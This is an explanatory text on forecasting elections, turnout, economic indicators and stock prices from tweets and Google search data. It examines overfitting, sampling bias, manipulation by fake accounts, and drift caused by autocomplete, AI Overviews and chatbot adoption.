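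Gayo-Avello's review covers 16 attempts to predict elections from tweets, about half of them successful. He was not a neutral reviewer, since he had written two of the critical papers. But he applied the same baseline to every election, assuming that each party or candidate would repeat its previous result. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Election | Previous result | Tweet counts | Sentiment |
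|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2008 (selected states) | 5.9 | 15.9 | 13.1 |
| Germany, 2009 | 3.8 | 1.7 | – |
| US Senate, 2010 (six races) | 8.9 | 17.1 | 7.6 |
| Ireland, 2011 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| Singapore, 2011 | 3.4 | 5.2 | – |
| Dutch Senate, 2011 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| French president, second round, 2012 | 4.7 | – | 3.3 |
| French parliament, first round, 2012 | 4.7 | – | 2.4 |

Tweet counts beat the baseline in three of six elections. Sentiment beat it in five, but the Irish and Dutch versions also used opinion polls. The two French results are the most encouraging because they came from a classifier trained on labelled tweets instead of a fixed list of words, but their errors were still larger than those of the polls.

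Nobody had published any of these predictions before the vote. A researcher who already knows the result can choose the parties, dates and keywords that fit it, perhaps without noticing. Failed studies are also less likely to be published, so the true success rate is probably lower than one half.

Livne and colleagues predicted the winners of 2010 races with 81.5% accuracy from information such as party and incumbency. Adding the candidates' own tweets raised this to 83.8%. MassINC Polling Group's *Twitter doesn't have pollsters running scared* (2013) describes how pollsters responded to a study that linked candidates' shares of tweets to their votes in 2010. The pollsters accepted that tweets had some predictive power, but found it small compared with incumbency and the district's usual party preference.

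In *Multi-cycle forecasting of Congressional elections with social media*, Huberty (2013) built a model from the language of tweets about the 2010 campaign. It beat the incumbency rule on 2010 races held out of the training data, but the advantage collapsed when he used it to forecast the 2012 election. Methods based on volume and sentiment also failed. Holding out races protects against overfitting to particular districts, but not against changes in what people talk about between elections.

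### Why volume is a poor count of votes

Suppose party $i$ wins $V_i$ votes and tweets mention it $k_i$ times for each of those votes. Its share of mentions is

$$\frac{V_i k_i}{\sum_j V_j k_j}$$

Parties' shares of mentions match their shares of the vote only if every party has the same number of mentions per vote. In Jungherr and colleagues' data, the Pirates had about 25 times as many mentions per vote as the CDU. Tumasjan and colleagues' result required the ratio to be similar for the six older parties, and nobody has explained why it should be.

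People mention politicians they dislike as well as those they support, so a forecast based on the number of mentions counts criticism as support. In the tweets that Tumasjan and colleagues collected about Horst Seehofer, the CSU's chairman, negative words outnumbered positive ones, and angry words were especially common.

Searches have the same problem. During the 2022 Senate campaign in Georgia, people searched for Herschel Walker almost three times as often as for Raphael Warnock, according to a personal project by Lundrigan, but Warnock won. Walker was a former football star who faced accusations about his private life, so people had reasons to look him up even if they didn't plan to vote for him. As with disease names, searches prompted by news can outnumber the searches that reflect what is being measured.

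Searches for candidates' names may predict results better in primaries, where voters choose among candidates of one party. Gabriel and Stephens-Davidowitz wrote in *The New York Times* before the 2016 presidential election that such searches had predicted primary results by state, but that predicting the general election was "not as simple as we'd hoped". Many primary candidates are little known, so a search for one may well reflect growing interest.

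Twitter users also differ from voters. In 2008, a website asked Twitter users to declare their vote on election day. About 86% of those who did had chosen Barack Obama, who won about 53% nationally. When Gayo-Avello tried to predict that election from tweets, he found Obama winning every state he studied, including Texas. He describes the failure in *Don't Turn Social Media Into Another 'Literary Digest' Poll* (2011). The title refers to an American magazine whose enormous 1936 presidential poll predicted the wrong winner. A larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from sampling an unrepresentative group.

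Pollsters correct for such differences by giving more weight to groups their sample underrepresents. Gayo-Avello tried this by matching about 2,500 users to public records to find their ages. Weighting by age reduced the error from 13.1 to 11.6 points, still about twice the error from predicting a repeat of the previous election's result. Age was only part of the problem, since people who tweet about politics differ from others of the same age. Gayo-Avello also cites a Pew Research study that found Twitter reactions more liberal than public opinion on some issues and more conservative on others, so no fixed correction would work.

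Sentiment analysis can distinguish support from attention only if it classifies tweets correctly. Metaxas and colleagues labelled 2,259 tweets about the Massachusetts race by hand, and the word list matched their labels 37% of the time, compared with about 33% for random choice among the three labels. The errors also need not cancel out. Among users who had declared their vote in 2008, 89% of those a similar method classified as Obama voters had voted for him, but only 18% of those it classified as John McCain voters had voted for McCain. Both figures are only slightly better than guessing, because nearly everyone in the group had voted for Obama.

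Campaigns can also manipulate the count. Before the Massachusetts election, a Republican group used fake accounts to tweet misleading claims about Coakley. Metaxas and colleagues had 925 of these tweets in their data. Counting mentions would have treated all of them as support for her. The word list did little better, marking 369 as positive, 212 as neutral and 344 as negative.

Better language software could fix many of the misreadings, but not the bias from who chooses to tweet. *Predicting the 2020 US Presidential Election with Twitter* (2021) reports that sentiment methods in this field had changed only slightly since Gayo-Avello's review.

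### Searches about how to vote

Search data have a clearer link to turnout than to the choice of candidate. Occasional voters may need to look up how to register or where to vote, which regular voters already know. Surveys are a weak guide to turnout. According to *Who Will Vote?* (Stephens-Davidowitz, 2013), 67% of people who will not vote tell pollsters that they almost certainly will.

Stephens-Davidowitz measured the change in such searches for each US state over four years:

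$$\Delta G = \ln\left(\frac{\text{October searches with "vote" or "voting"}}{\text{all October searches}}\right)_{t} - \ln\left(\frac{\text{October searches with "vote" or "voting"}}{\text{all October searches}}\right)_{t-4}$$

Comparing each state with itself removes lasting differences between states. He chose the two most obvious words instead of testing thousands, which limits accidental matches. He left out California, Delaware, Vermont and Virginia because Google's 2011 change to its location data seemed to have distorted their figures.

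In the 2008 and 2010 elections, $\Delta G$ explained 20% to 40% of the variation between states in how turnout had changed. Controlling for changes in registration and early voting barely affected this result, so the searches added information beyond those public figures.

Stephens-Davidowitz then published predictions for the 2012 election on the morning of the vote, whereas the Twitter studies had not published theirs in advance. His predicted changes in state turnout correlated with the actual changes, somewhat weakly when states were weighted equally and much more strongly when larger states were given more weight. This is consistent with search data being noisier in small places.

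The predictions missed a national fall in turnout. Searches about voting had fallen across the country since 2008, but he took this for a quirk of the data and assumed that overall turnout would stay the same. The method also underestimated turnout in some of the same states in 2008, 2010 and 2012, which suggests that allowing for each state's long-term trend would improve it.

He also used searches in local media markets to predict who would vote. Between 2004 and 2008, searches had grown most in areas with large Black populations, which matched the rise in Black turnout when Obama first ran. For 2012, he predicted that Black voters would again make up 13% of the electorate, while some pollsters expected a decline. He also predicted that the Hispanic share would rise from 9% to 10% and that Mormon turnout would increase, since the Republican candidate, Mitt Romney, was Mormon.

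These predictions were largely correct, but search data accounts for only part of their accuracy. The Black share matched a baseline of no change, and the Hispanic forecast came from population growth. Search data was most clearly successful in predicting higher turnout among Mormons, a small group concentrated in a few areas. Higher turnout in a group spread evenly across the country would be much harder to detect, because no area's searches would stand out.

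Knowing turnout does not necessarily help to predict the winner. Occasional voters in the United States leaned Democratic at the time, so a rise in searches about voting should have meant that Democrats would outperform their polls. This was true on average in the 2010 midterms but not in the presidential elections of 2008 and 2012, which is weak evidence for adjusting polls in this way.

### Racist searches and Obama's vote share

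Search data may also reveal attitudes that people hide from pollsters. In a 2014 paper, Stephens-Davidowitz estimated how many votes Obama had lost because of racism, based on how often people in each area searched for a racist slur. He used only searches made up to 2007, so that reactions to Obama's candidacy could not affect the measure. He then compared Obama's result in each area with that of John Kerry, the white Democratic candidate in 2004.

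Obama did worse than expected in areas where people searched more often for a racial slur. Moon and Barlev (2026), in a tutorial on Google search data for psychologists, report an estimated loss of about 4% of the national popular vote. Most commentators had concluded from national polls that race played little part in the election.

Two strengths of the design are that the searches came before the votes and that comparing Obama with Kerry controls for an area's usual party preference. The measure is also plausible because people have less reason to hide their views when searching in private than when talking to an interviewer.

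The estimate of a 4% national loss depends on stronger assumptions than the pattern across areas does. Areas with many searches for slurs may have been moving away from the Democrats for other reasons, such as their economies or Obama's policies, and researchers can control only for differences they have measured. Some people search for a slur to find a song or a comedy routine, which distorts the comparison if such searches are more common in some areas than in others. Area figures also don't show whether the people who searched were the ones who withheld their votes. Turning differences between areas into a national loss requires an assumption about how a place without prejudice would have voted, which can't be checked because no such place exists.

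The pattern is therefore good evidence that Obama lost votes to racial prejudice, but weaker evidence of how many he lost. Official results can be used to check a forecast of his vote share, but not an estimate of the votes he lost, because they don't show how he would have done if voters had ignored his race.

The same difficulty is greater where polls themselves are suspect. Foa and Nezi (2023), cited by Moon and Barlev, used Google searches to study public opinion in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Official surveys showed a contented population united behind the war, while searches pointed to widespread dissent, financial stress and falling well-being. People under censorship have good reason to be more honest with a search engine than with a pollster, but without a trustworthy survey it is hard to tell how many people a rise in searches represents.

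## Estimating unemployment, spending and share prices

Governments measure unemployment, sales and output, so researchers can check a search-based estimate against an official figure within weeks or months. But official figures come late and statisticians often revise them. Most countries publish gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, only once a quarter. People search online for jobs and cars every day. A central bank that sets interest rates in mid-June wants to know how the economy is doing that month, and searches already contain some information about it.

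### Car sales and unemployment claims

Many later studies copied the method of Choi and Varian (2012), in *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, who both worked at Google. They began with a baseline that estimates a month's sales at American car and parts dealers from sales one month and twelve months earlier:

$$y_t = b_0 + b_1 y_{t-1} + b_{12} y_{t-12} + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of sales in month $t$ and $e_t$ is the error. They then added Google's indices for two categories of searches, "Trucks & SUVs" ($u_t$) and "Automotive Insurance" ($v_t$):

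$$y_t = b_0 + b_1 y_{t-1} + b_{12} y_{t-12} + c_1 u_t + c_2 v_t + e_t$$

Choi and Varian do not explain why the weight was positive for truck searches and negative for insurance searches. To test the equations, they forecast each month's sales from June 2005 onward with weights estimated only from earlier months. Each forecast could be made before the official sales figure was published, two weeks after the month ends.

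They did the same for the number of new claims Americans file for unemployment benefits each week, using the previous week's claims as the baseline, and for an Australian index of consumer confidence. The table gives the mean absolute errors. The recession lasted from December 2007 to June 2009.

| Series and period | Error without searches | Error with searches | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car sales, all months | 6.34% | 5.66% | −11% |
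| Car sales, recession | 8.86% | 6.96% | −21% |
| Unemployment claims, all weeks | 3.37% | 3.68% | +9% |
| Unemployment claims, recession | 3.98% | 3.44% | −14% |
| Consumer confidence, all months | 3.63% | 3.29% | −9% |

Most of the improvement in the car sales estimates came during the recession. The figures in the table imply that adding search data reduced the error by only about 5% in the other months.

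Adding search data made forecasts of unemployment claims less accurate over the whole period. Choi and Varian put the loss of accuracy at 5.95%, but their two error figures imply 9%. The Department of Labor publishes each week's claims the following Thursday, and the number usually changes little from week to week, so the previous week's figure is a very good forecast.

They stress that searches helped at turning points, when claims began to rise or fall. Including searches reduced the error around all four turning points they marked, by 22%, 12%, 1% and 3%. But they marked these points on a graph of the finished series. A forecaster in March 2009 could not have known that claims were about to turn, and using searches every week would have produced larger errors overall than ignoring them.

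The choice of categories also weakens the test. Choi and Varian found the two car categories through "a little experimentation" with data up to 2011. Their forecast for 2006 therefore used weights based on data from before 2006, but categories picked partly because they fitted later years. For consumer confidence, an automatic procedure selected the category "Crime & Justice". Choi and Varian had no explanation for this and said nobody could know whether the correlation would last.

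"Predicting the Present with Google Trends" reports that adding search data to a model tends to reduce its prediction errors by 5% to 20%. That range fairly summarizes the results for car sales and consumer confidence, but it leaves out the full-period result for unemployment claims.

### The car-sales model after 2011

Coupé (2018) reran the car-sales equation in *Replicating "Predicting the present with Google trends"*. He reproduced Choi and Varian's results exactly using their data and code. He then downloaded new data, extended the period to 2017 and tried the same two categories on car sales in New Zealand. The table gives the share of the variation in sales that the equation accounts for, adjusted for its number of terms.

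| Country and period (from January 2004) | Without searches | With searches |
|---|---|---|
| United States, to June 2011 | 71.4% | 78.3% |
| United States, to July 2017 | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| New Zealand, to June 2011 | 48.2% | 52.8% |
| New Zealand, to July 2017 | 76.7% | 77.2% |

In the United States, searches explained 24% of the variation that the baseline left unexplained up to 2011, but only 11% over the longer period to 2017. The weight on truck searches fell from 0.95 to 0.34. Because the longer period includes the shorter one, the weight for 2011 to 2017 alone was probably even lower. In New Zealand, searches added almost nothing once the data ran to 2017. Coupé suggests that searches may work less well in small countries because fewer people are searching.

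These figures measure how well the equation fits past data, not how well it forecasts. Still, a decline would be expected if searches help mostly in recessions, since the added years included no recession. A change in how people shop for cars could also have caused it.

Coupé also worked with a different vintage of the data, so his sales figures and search index both differed slightly from those Choi and Varian had used. Simon van Norden had made a similar complaint about the unemployment example, and Varian replied to it in *Can Google Trends Data Be Replicated?* He plotted a 2011 download of Google's welfare and unemployment category against one from 2017, and the two nearly coincided after rescaling. This is reassuring for a category that covers a great many searches, but it may not hold for single words, for which the index can differ widely from one draw to the next. Varian recommends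 that researchers save the data they used, as they should with government statistics.

### Films, games and brands

Last month's car sales are an obvious baseline for predicting this month's, but a new film has no earlier sales. Search data therefore seemed well suited to predicting the success of films, video games and songs, which Sharad Goel and four colleagues at Yahoo tried to do in a paper published in 2010. *What Can Search Predict?* (Goel 2009) summarises the results.

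Goel and colleagues used search volume to forecast films' opening-weekend revenue, games' first-month sales and songs' positions on the Billboard Hot 100 chart, days to weeks ahead. Searches predicted all three, but models built from other public data often did better, and adding searches to those models generally brought only modest improvements. They make the same point about flu, where searches had a correlation of about 0.95 with cases but simple statistical models do about as well, or better.

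He compares this to forecasting the weather in Cold Bay, Alaska, which has only about ten sunny days a year. Anyone who predicts clouds there every day will be right 97% of the time.

Goel concluded that search data can still help where nobody has built a good baseline or where a small gain is worth money, because they are cheap, immediate and available for almost any subject. China's retail sales, where Song and Coupé reported a gain of more than 40%, may be such a case.

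Searches also reflect some kinds of spending much better than others. *Aggregating Google Trends* (France and Shi, 2017) compared American searches for 100 leading brands with a consultancy's ranking of the brands by value, and found a correlation of a little under 0.5. Firms that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM and Accenture, attracted far fewer searches than their brand value would suggest. An index of brand searches is therefore more likely to follow household shopping than business investment.

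Building such an index is hard because Google compares at most five terms at a time and rounds the results. If one brand scores 100 and another scores 1, the true ratio between them could be from about 66 to 201. France and Shi reduced this error by comparing each brand with ten others and taking the median of the resulting ratios.

### Unemployment in Germany and the United States

Askitas and Zimmermann (2009) studied German unemployment using searches chosen for their meaning. According to IZA World of Labor, these were searches for the main job sites, the unemployment office and short-time work, the scheme that subsidises reduced hours. Choosing searches this way makes accidental matches much less likely than picking them by correlation from 50 million candidates, as Google Flu Trends did.

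Searches for short-time work are an ambiguous indicator of unemployment. They could rise before unemployment does, because workers whose hours are cut may fear losing their jobs. But short-time work schemes exist to prevent layoffs, so the same searches could also rise when a scheme is keeping unemployment down.

D'Amuri and Marcucci (2017) found that Google searches for jobs helped forecast the US unemployment rate. Medeiros and Pires cite that paper as a good example of how to handle differences between repeated samples of Google Trends data.

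Other estimates of the benefit vary in size. Tuhkuri (2016), in *Forecasting Unemployment with Google Searches*, also found that searches improved forecasts of US unemployment, but the improvement was modest and limited to the near future and to some periods. Schütte (2018), in *In Search of a Job*, reports that searches predicted growth in US employment far better than models based on economic, financial and survey data.

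The two results may be compatible, because the studies predict different things. The unemployment rate is a level that moves slowly, so forecasts based on its past values are hard to improve. Employment growth is a change, and past values are less useful for predicting it, so search data can add more to the forecast, as Yang and colleagues had found with flu.

Government policy can also alter the link between searches and unemployment. If people look for work less urgently when benefits last longer, extending benefits will lower the search index without anyone finding a job. Choi and Varian mention a study by Baker and Fradkin that used Google data to examine this response. The response is a useful finding for research on job search, but it adds error to estimates of the number of unemployed people.

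### Weekly estimates of GDP

In spring 2020, lockdowns shut down much of the world economy within weeks, while GDP figures still came out quarterly. Economists normally use monthly business surveys to track the economy between GDP releases, but these can become unreliable when activity changes abruptly, according to VoxEU's *Tracking GDP using Google Trends and machine learning*. They mostly ask firms whether business has improved or worsened, so they show how widespread a downturn is more clearly than how severe it is.

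*Tracking activity in real time with Google Trends* (Woloszko, 2020) presented the Weekly Tracker of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which estimated GDP growth for 46 economies from Google searches. Woloszko first removed a slow drift that many of the search series shared. He then trained a neural network, a program that can learn curved as well as straight-line relations, to estimate quarterly GDP growth from searches, and applied it to weekly searches.

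He trained one network on all 46 countries together because each had so little data. Google's data begin in 2004, so a single country had only 64 quarters by the end of 2019, which is very little for a neural network. Pooling the countries gives almost 3,000 observations. These contain less information than 3,000 independent observations would, since events such as the 2008 financial crisis hit most of the countries at once.

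*Tracking activity in real time with Google Trends* lists "bankruptcies", "economic crisis", "investment", "luggage" and "mortgage" among the topics that predicted growth best. Luggage makes sense because people who cancel their holidays don't need to buy suitcases. Searches for "economic crisis" are more likely to be prompted by news coverage.

In simulations of how it would have performed at the time, the Tracker did better than a model based only on past GDP growth. According to Macro Hive's *Can Google Trends accurately forecast GDP growth*, it picked up on average 60% of the fall in output in the second quarter of 2020. At that rate, it would have estimated a 9% fall for a country whose GDP fell by 15%. This is a large error by normal standards, but past growth alone would have given almost no warning of a collapse. The network may have underestimated the fall because no earlier quarter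 in the data was nearly as bad.

The weekly figures are harder to judge than the quarterly ones because no statistical office publishes weekly GDP. Researchers can compare the estimates for a whole quarter with official GDP, but they can't check whether output fell in the week when the Tracker showed a drop.

OECD's *Weekly Tracker of GDP growth* describes the Tracker as one of several indicators that the organisation's forecasters used. The OECD never treated it as an official forecast. The series ends on 23 April 2023, and a data company's copy, Alphacast's *[DISCONTINUED] Activity*, marks it as discontinued.

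### Trading on "debt"

Share prices are available to the second, so the reason to use search data is to predict next week's price, not to estimate today's. Prediction is much harder, because if a public signal reliably showed that prices would rise on Monday, traders would buy on Friday and the rise would come early.

Preis, Moat and Stanley (2013), in *Quantifying Trading Behavior in Financial Markets Using Google Trends*, nevertheless reported large profits from a simple rule. They reasoned that worried investors look for information before they sell. For a given word, they compared each week's search volume $n(t)$ with its average over the previous $k$ weeks:

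$$\Delta n(t) = n(t) - \frac{n(t-1) + n(t-2) + \dots + n(t-k)}{k}$$

Preis and colleagues tested a trading rule on 98 words, many of them about finance, using prices from January 2004 to February 2011. If searches for a word had risen ($\Delta n > 0$), the rule was to sell the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, at the start of the next week and buy it back a week later. If searches had fallen, the rule was to buy first and sell a week later.

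The best word was "debt", which would have brought a profit of 326% with $k = 3$, compared with 16% from holding the index. The second-best word was "color", and "restaurant" came fourth.

Choosing the best word afterwards can produce a profit of this size from pure luck. Suppose that the index typically moves by 2.5% a week and that a trader tosses a coin to decide whether to buy or sell. Over the 372 weeks of the study, the trader's total return, measured in logarithms, averages zero with a standard deviation of $0.025 \times \sqrt{372} \approx 0.48$. A single trader is unlikely to get rich. But the luckiest of 98 such traders will typically finish about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, at 1.2, and

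$$e^{1.2} - 1 \approx 2.3$$

which is a profit of about 230%. Preis and colleagues also tried six values of $k$ for each word. The luckiest of $98 \times 6 = 588$ independent traders would typically make about 340%. The six versions of a word trade in similar ways, so the right comparison lies somewhere between the two figures.

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013), in *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, showed this with real searches for words unrelated to finance. They applied the rule, with $k = 10$, to a fund that tracks the 500 largest American companies. They scored each word by its $t$-statistic, which is the average weekly return divided by the standard deviation of the weekly returns, multiplied by the square root of the number of weeks. By chance alone, a $t$-statistic is above 2 or below −2 about one time in twenty.

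| List | Best word | $t$-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 200 illnesses | "bone cancer" | 2.4 |
| 100 classic cars | "Shelby GT 500" | 2.4 |
| 100 arcade games | "Moon Patrol" | 2.7 |
| Words used by Preis and colleagues | "Nasdaq", "investment" | 2.0 |

The name of a 1980s arcade game did better than any financial word at predicting share prices. In the original study, "color" did almost as well as "debt", with a $t$-statistic of 2.2 against 2.3. The paper and the press discussed only "debt", because it is easy to tell a story about debt and a market crash.

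Preis and colleagues explain that "debt" has an obvious connection with the recent financial crisis, but a trader in January 2004 did not know that a debt crisis was coming. That trader also could not have followed the rule, because, as Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed point out, Google's data were not reliably available before August 2008, more than halfway through the test. Trading fees, which Preis and colleagues left out, are a smaller problem. At 0.02% per trade, they would reduce the 326% return to about 270%.

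The average return across all 98 words supports Preis and colleagues better than the result for "debt" does. It was 0.6 standard deviations above that of random trading, and choosing the best word afterwards can't explain an average across all of them. The difference was highly significant in their test, but the test treated the 98 words as independent. The strategies based on these words all traded the same index in the same weeks, and people search for many financial words at once in a crisis, so a few lucky weeks in 2008 could have raised the returns for dozens of words.

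Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed accept that there may be a weak signal. Da, Engelberg and Gao had earlier found that, on average across some 3,000 American companies, private investors traded more when searches rose. Share prices then tended to rise for about two weeks and fall back within the year, whereas the rule of Preis and colleagues relies on a fall within a week. When Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed ran a more careful simulation that included fees, none of the four word lists predicted the index well enough to be useful. They report that other words, applied to other assets, were profitable. Outsiders cannot check this, because one of the two researchers worked for an investment firm and they do not name the words or the assets.

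A fairer test would choose the words using only data from before each trade. *Revisiting the use of web search data for stock market movements* describes such a strategy. Every week, the strategy used Google Correlate to find the searches that had best matched the Dow Jones index in a recent period, dropped the less useful ones and used the rest to predict the next two weeks. This removes hindsight from the choice of words, although a word that recently matched the index by luck can still enter the model. The test could not be extended to later years because Google Correlate's data stopped in March 2017.

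## What happens when search engines and their users change

Drift is a change over time in the relation between searches and the event they are used to measure. The shrinking weight on truck searches in Coupé's car-sales equation may be an example.

Suppose 1,000 people in a city have flu and 40% of them look it up once, which makes 400 searches. A model that has learned this ratio divides the searches by 0.4 and correctly estimates 1,000 cases. A few years later another 1,000 people have flu, but half of those who would once have used Google now ask a chatbot. Only 200 of them search, the model still divides by 0.4, and it estimates 500 cases. If $a_0$ is the number of searches per case when the researcher fitted the model and $a_t$ is the number now, the estimate is

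$$\hat{E}_t = \frac{a_t}{a_0}\,E_t$$

Averaging several draws reduces sampling noise but does not correct drift. If a single draw has noise of 10%, the city's estimate will usually fall between 450 and 550. Averaging 25 draws narrows that to between 490 and 510, which is still half the true number. Drift can also push estimates in the same direction for months, whereas sampling noise raises them in some weeks and lowers them in others, so it could not have kept Google Flu Trends too high in almost every week for two years.

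### Suggestions, new wording and different users

Google's autocomplete offers to finish a query as someone types it. Google says it draws these predictions from real searches, picking common and trending ones that fit the letters typed so far, the user's location and their earlier searches. Popular wordings therefore get more exposure, and some people who would have typed something else accept them.

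Google's search suggestions can increase searches for a phrase even when no more people are ill. Suppose 1,000 people a day search about flu, 300 of them with the words "flu symptoms". If Google starts to suggest that wording and a tenth of the other 700 accept it, searches for "flu symptoms" rise from 300 to 370, or 23%. A series for "flu" would change much less, because it already included most of the other wordings. Google also blocks suggestions that break its policies, so a suggestion can disappear for reasons unrelated to how often people search for the phrase. Search suggestions were one suspected cause of the errors in Google Flu Trends.

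New search features can directly change how people word their queries. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) mentions that people can hide Google's AI-written summary by adding "-AI" to a query. A system that counts exact wordings, as Google Flu Trends did, would treat "flu symptoms -AI" as a new query. Google Trends might exclude it, because it filters out queries with special characters. Google does not say whether a minus sign counts as one.

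New words have no search history from which a model can be estimated. In *SignalAudit-QD*, Rafe, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) tested whether patent publications help to forecast American searches for 20 AI-related terms. For eight of them, Google Trends showed zero in at least half of the months before the test period began in 2020. A researcher who wants to add a new term to an old model may have to wait years for enough data to estimate its weight.

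The people who search also change. Alby points out in *5 Reasons why you misunderstand Google Trends* that Google has lost some queries to Amazon and Pinterest because people go straight to the site where they expect to find something. Google Trends users must also choose between separate series for web search, images, news, Shopping and YouTube. If younger people switch to video before older people do, a web-search series for a symptom will increasingly reflect illness among older people.

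### AI answers on the results page

Google places AI Overviews, which are written summaries, above the ordinary results by default, whereas people have to choose to use a chatbot. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyzed the browsing records of a panel of users and found that about 18% of their Google searches in 2025 produced an AI Overview. Users clicked a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. The comparison is observational, and overviews may appear mostly for searches that would have led to fewer clicks anyway.

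Fewer clicks would lower Wikipedia page views and other counts of website visits. They have no direct effect on Google Trends, which counts queries. Whether people search again after reading an AI answer matters more for Google Trends.

AI answers led people to search more in a randomised experiment on *The Washington Post*'s own site search, reported in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026). From 1 October to 7 November 2024, 37,561 readers searched the same archive, and 10,922 of them also saw an AI answer above the usual results. Those readers made 29% more searches per person than the rest. Their searches were also 11 percentage points more likely to lead straight to another search, with no article opened in between. About 21% of searches ended the visit in both groups, so the answers did not send more people away satisfied, at least not right away.

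Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the click comparison, but it comes from one newspaper's archive around a presidential election. The result may not carry over to symptom searches, because someone with a fever who asks Google how long flu lasts may well stop after one answer. If it does carry over, the error would be in the opposite direction from the chatbot example. With 29% more searches per ill person and no change in other searches, a model with a fixed coefficient would overestimate cases by 29%.

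### People who ask a chatbot instead

According to Shi, Gu and Zhu's *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached one-fifth of Google's. The figure counts only requests for which ChatgPT searches the web, so it leaves out every question the model answers from its training. The source of the Google figure is unclear. The ratio also doesn't show how many of those requests replaced a Google search, because people ask chatbots things they would never have typed into a search box.

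Shi and colleagues studied the browsing records of 45,386 American households from October 2024 to July 2025. They compared households that had started using ChatGPT with those that started later. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly after a household first used ChatGPT and then fell. By weeks 20 to 30, they were down by about 39% of their earlier average.

Households choose when to start using ChatGPT, and whatever made them start may also have changed how they search. So Shi and colleagues also used a date that OpenAI chose, 5 February 2025, when it opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Households that gained access this way showed no detectable overall change in conventional searching compared with households that had used Google's chatbot Gemini. Only households that had previously searched little cut back, by 3.71 searches a week, or 36%.

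The two results are hard to reduce to one number. The 39% probably overstates the effect of ChatGPT's web search alone, since the chatbot can replace many searches without looking anything up. It also applied to few people, since ChatGPT reached at most about 8% of active households a month in these data. If those households searched as much as everyone else, a 39% fall among them would have cut all conventional searches by about 3%. ChatGPT has grown since then. The data also cover only desktop computers, and people who are ill in bed are more likely to use a phone.

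Shi and colleagues could not see what people asked, so their data do not show whether health questions moved to chatbots faster than others. The researchers distinguish needs that an answer can meet, such as a calculation or product information, from those that require a particular website, such as watching a video. "Is a fever of 39 dangerous?" is the first kind of need, and a search for a job site's name is the second. This gives reason to suspect that health questions did move faster, so symptom series may drift more than the job-site series that economists use.

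Symptom searches still tracked symptoms reasonably well shortly before these changes. *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence* compared them with a survey of symptoms in the English population in winter 2023/24. The growth rates matched, as did the timing, shape and number of peaks. But ChatGPT only got web search in October 2024, and a match in shape over one winter can't reveal a slow loss of searchers, which mainly affects search volume from one year to the next.

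### A fall in volume or a fall in share

Google Trends divides the number of searches for a term by the total number of searches, so the index doesn't necessarily fall when people stop using Google. The table uses invented numbers for a place where the amount of flu stays the same.

| | Flu searches | All searches | Share | Change in volume | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 10 million | 0.100% | – | – |
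| Other searches grow | 10,000 | 12.5 million | 0.080% | 0% | −20% |
| Chatbots take a fifth of all searches | 8,000 | 8 million | 0.100% | −20% | 0% |
| Chatbots take mainly health searches | 8,000 | 10 million | 0.080% | −20% | −20% |
| Chatbots take mainly other searches | 10,000 | 8 million | 0.125% | 0% | +25% |

In the third row, a fifth of flu searches have disappeared and the index has not moved. In the last row, flu seems to have risen by a quarter. Readers can't tell the second row from the fourth from the index alone, although people have stopped searching for flu in only one of them. Google's advertising tool, Keyword Planner, gives search counts that could distinguish the two, but according to Alby these are monthly and went back only four years.

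The total can also jump within hours. Google said that Search usage reached a record high during Argentina's comeback win over Egypt at the World Cup in July 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Google Says Search Hit All-Time Usage High During World Cup*), but it gave no numbers (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Wins A Big Moment As Argentina Takes Lead In World Cup*). If the match raised total searches by 25%, the hourly index for an unrelated word searched as often as usual would have dropped by 20%, as in the second row. A record during one match is weak evidence of whether people use Google more or less over a whole year.

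AI features make it less clear what the total includes. Google's AI Mode, which works like a chatbot, may run its own searches to answer a question, and Google leaves these out of Google Trends. Rijo takes this to mean that Google Trends measures what people type and excludes machine traffic. But Google does not say whether a question that a person types into AI Mode counts as a search. If it doesn't, Google Trends can lose searches when people switch to AI Mode, even though they are still using Google.

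### Automated searches and fake posts

Anyone can try to raise a term's index with automated searches. In April 2026, Google wrote that Google Trends "can also reflect irregular search activity". By July, it had changed the text to claim that it filters out "the vast majority" of such activity and that the rest appears only "in very rare cases". Google publishes no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether it improved the filter or only changed the description.

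The effort needed to fake a spike depends on the term. Germans search for "sofa" about 200,000 times a month, so doubling the count for one day would take roughly 6,700 extra searches. These would have to look as if they came from different people, since Google drops quick repeats by the same person. A symptom that gets 50 searches a day in a small city would need only 50 more. Local series for rare words are the easiest to distort and also the noisiest, so a fake spike in them would be hard to recognise.

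Posts are easier to fake than searches because fake posts are meant to be public. The fake accounts in the 2010 Massachusetts Senate race distorted Metaxas and colleagues' data, although the people behind them were trying to influence voters. Someone paid to promote a product or a politician can likewise distort an index without knowing the index exists.

### Markets that pay out on Google's rankings

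Prediction markets give people a direct financial reason to care about search rankings. On Polymarket, users trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%. One market asked who would be the most-searched person on Google in 2025. Accrue's *#1 Searched Person on Google this year?* puts the market's total trading volume at $57.1 million.

The market's title did not quite match its payout rule. The market paid out according to Google's annual "Year in Search" list, which ranks the top *trending* people (Sherwood News, *Singer d4vd has been named top trending person on Google in 2025*). Trending usually refers to a rise in searches, so someone with steady fame can have more searches in total and still rank lower. A trader who estimated total searches perfectly could therefore have lost.

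The singer D4vd came first on the list Google published on 4 December 2025. He had been in the news over a killing. Prosecutors later charged him with murder, and he pleaded not guilty. On 29 November, his odds of coming first were 0.2% on the market, according to Squiffs in *Polymarket Users Suspect Insider Trading After Google Trend Markets Crown Surprise Winner*.

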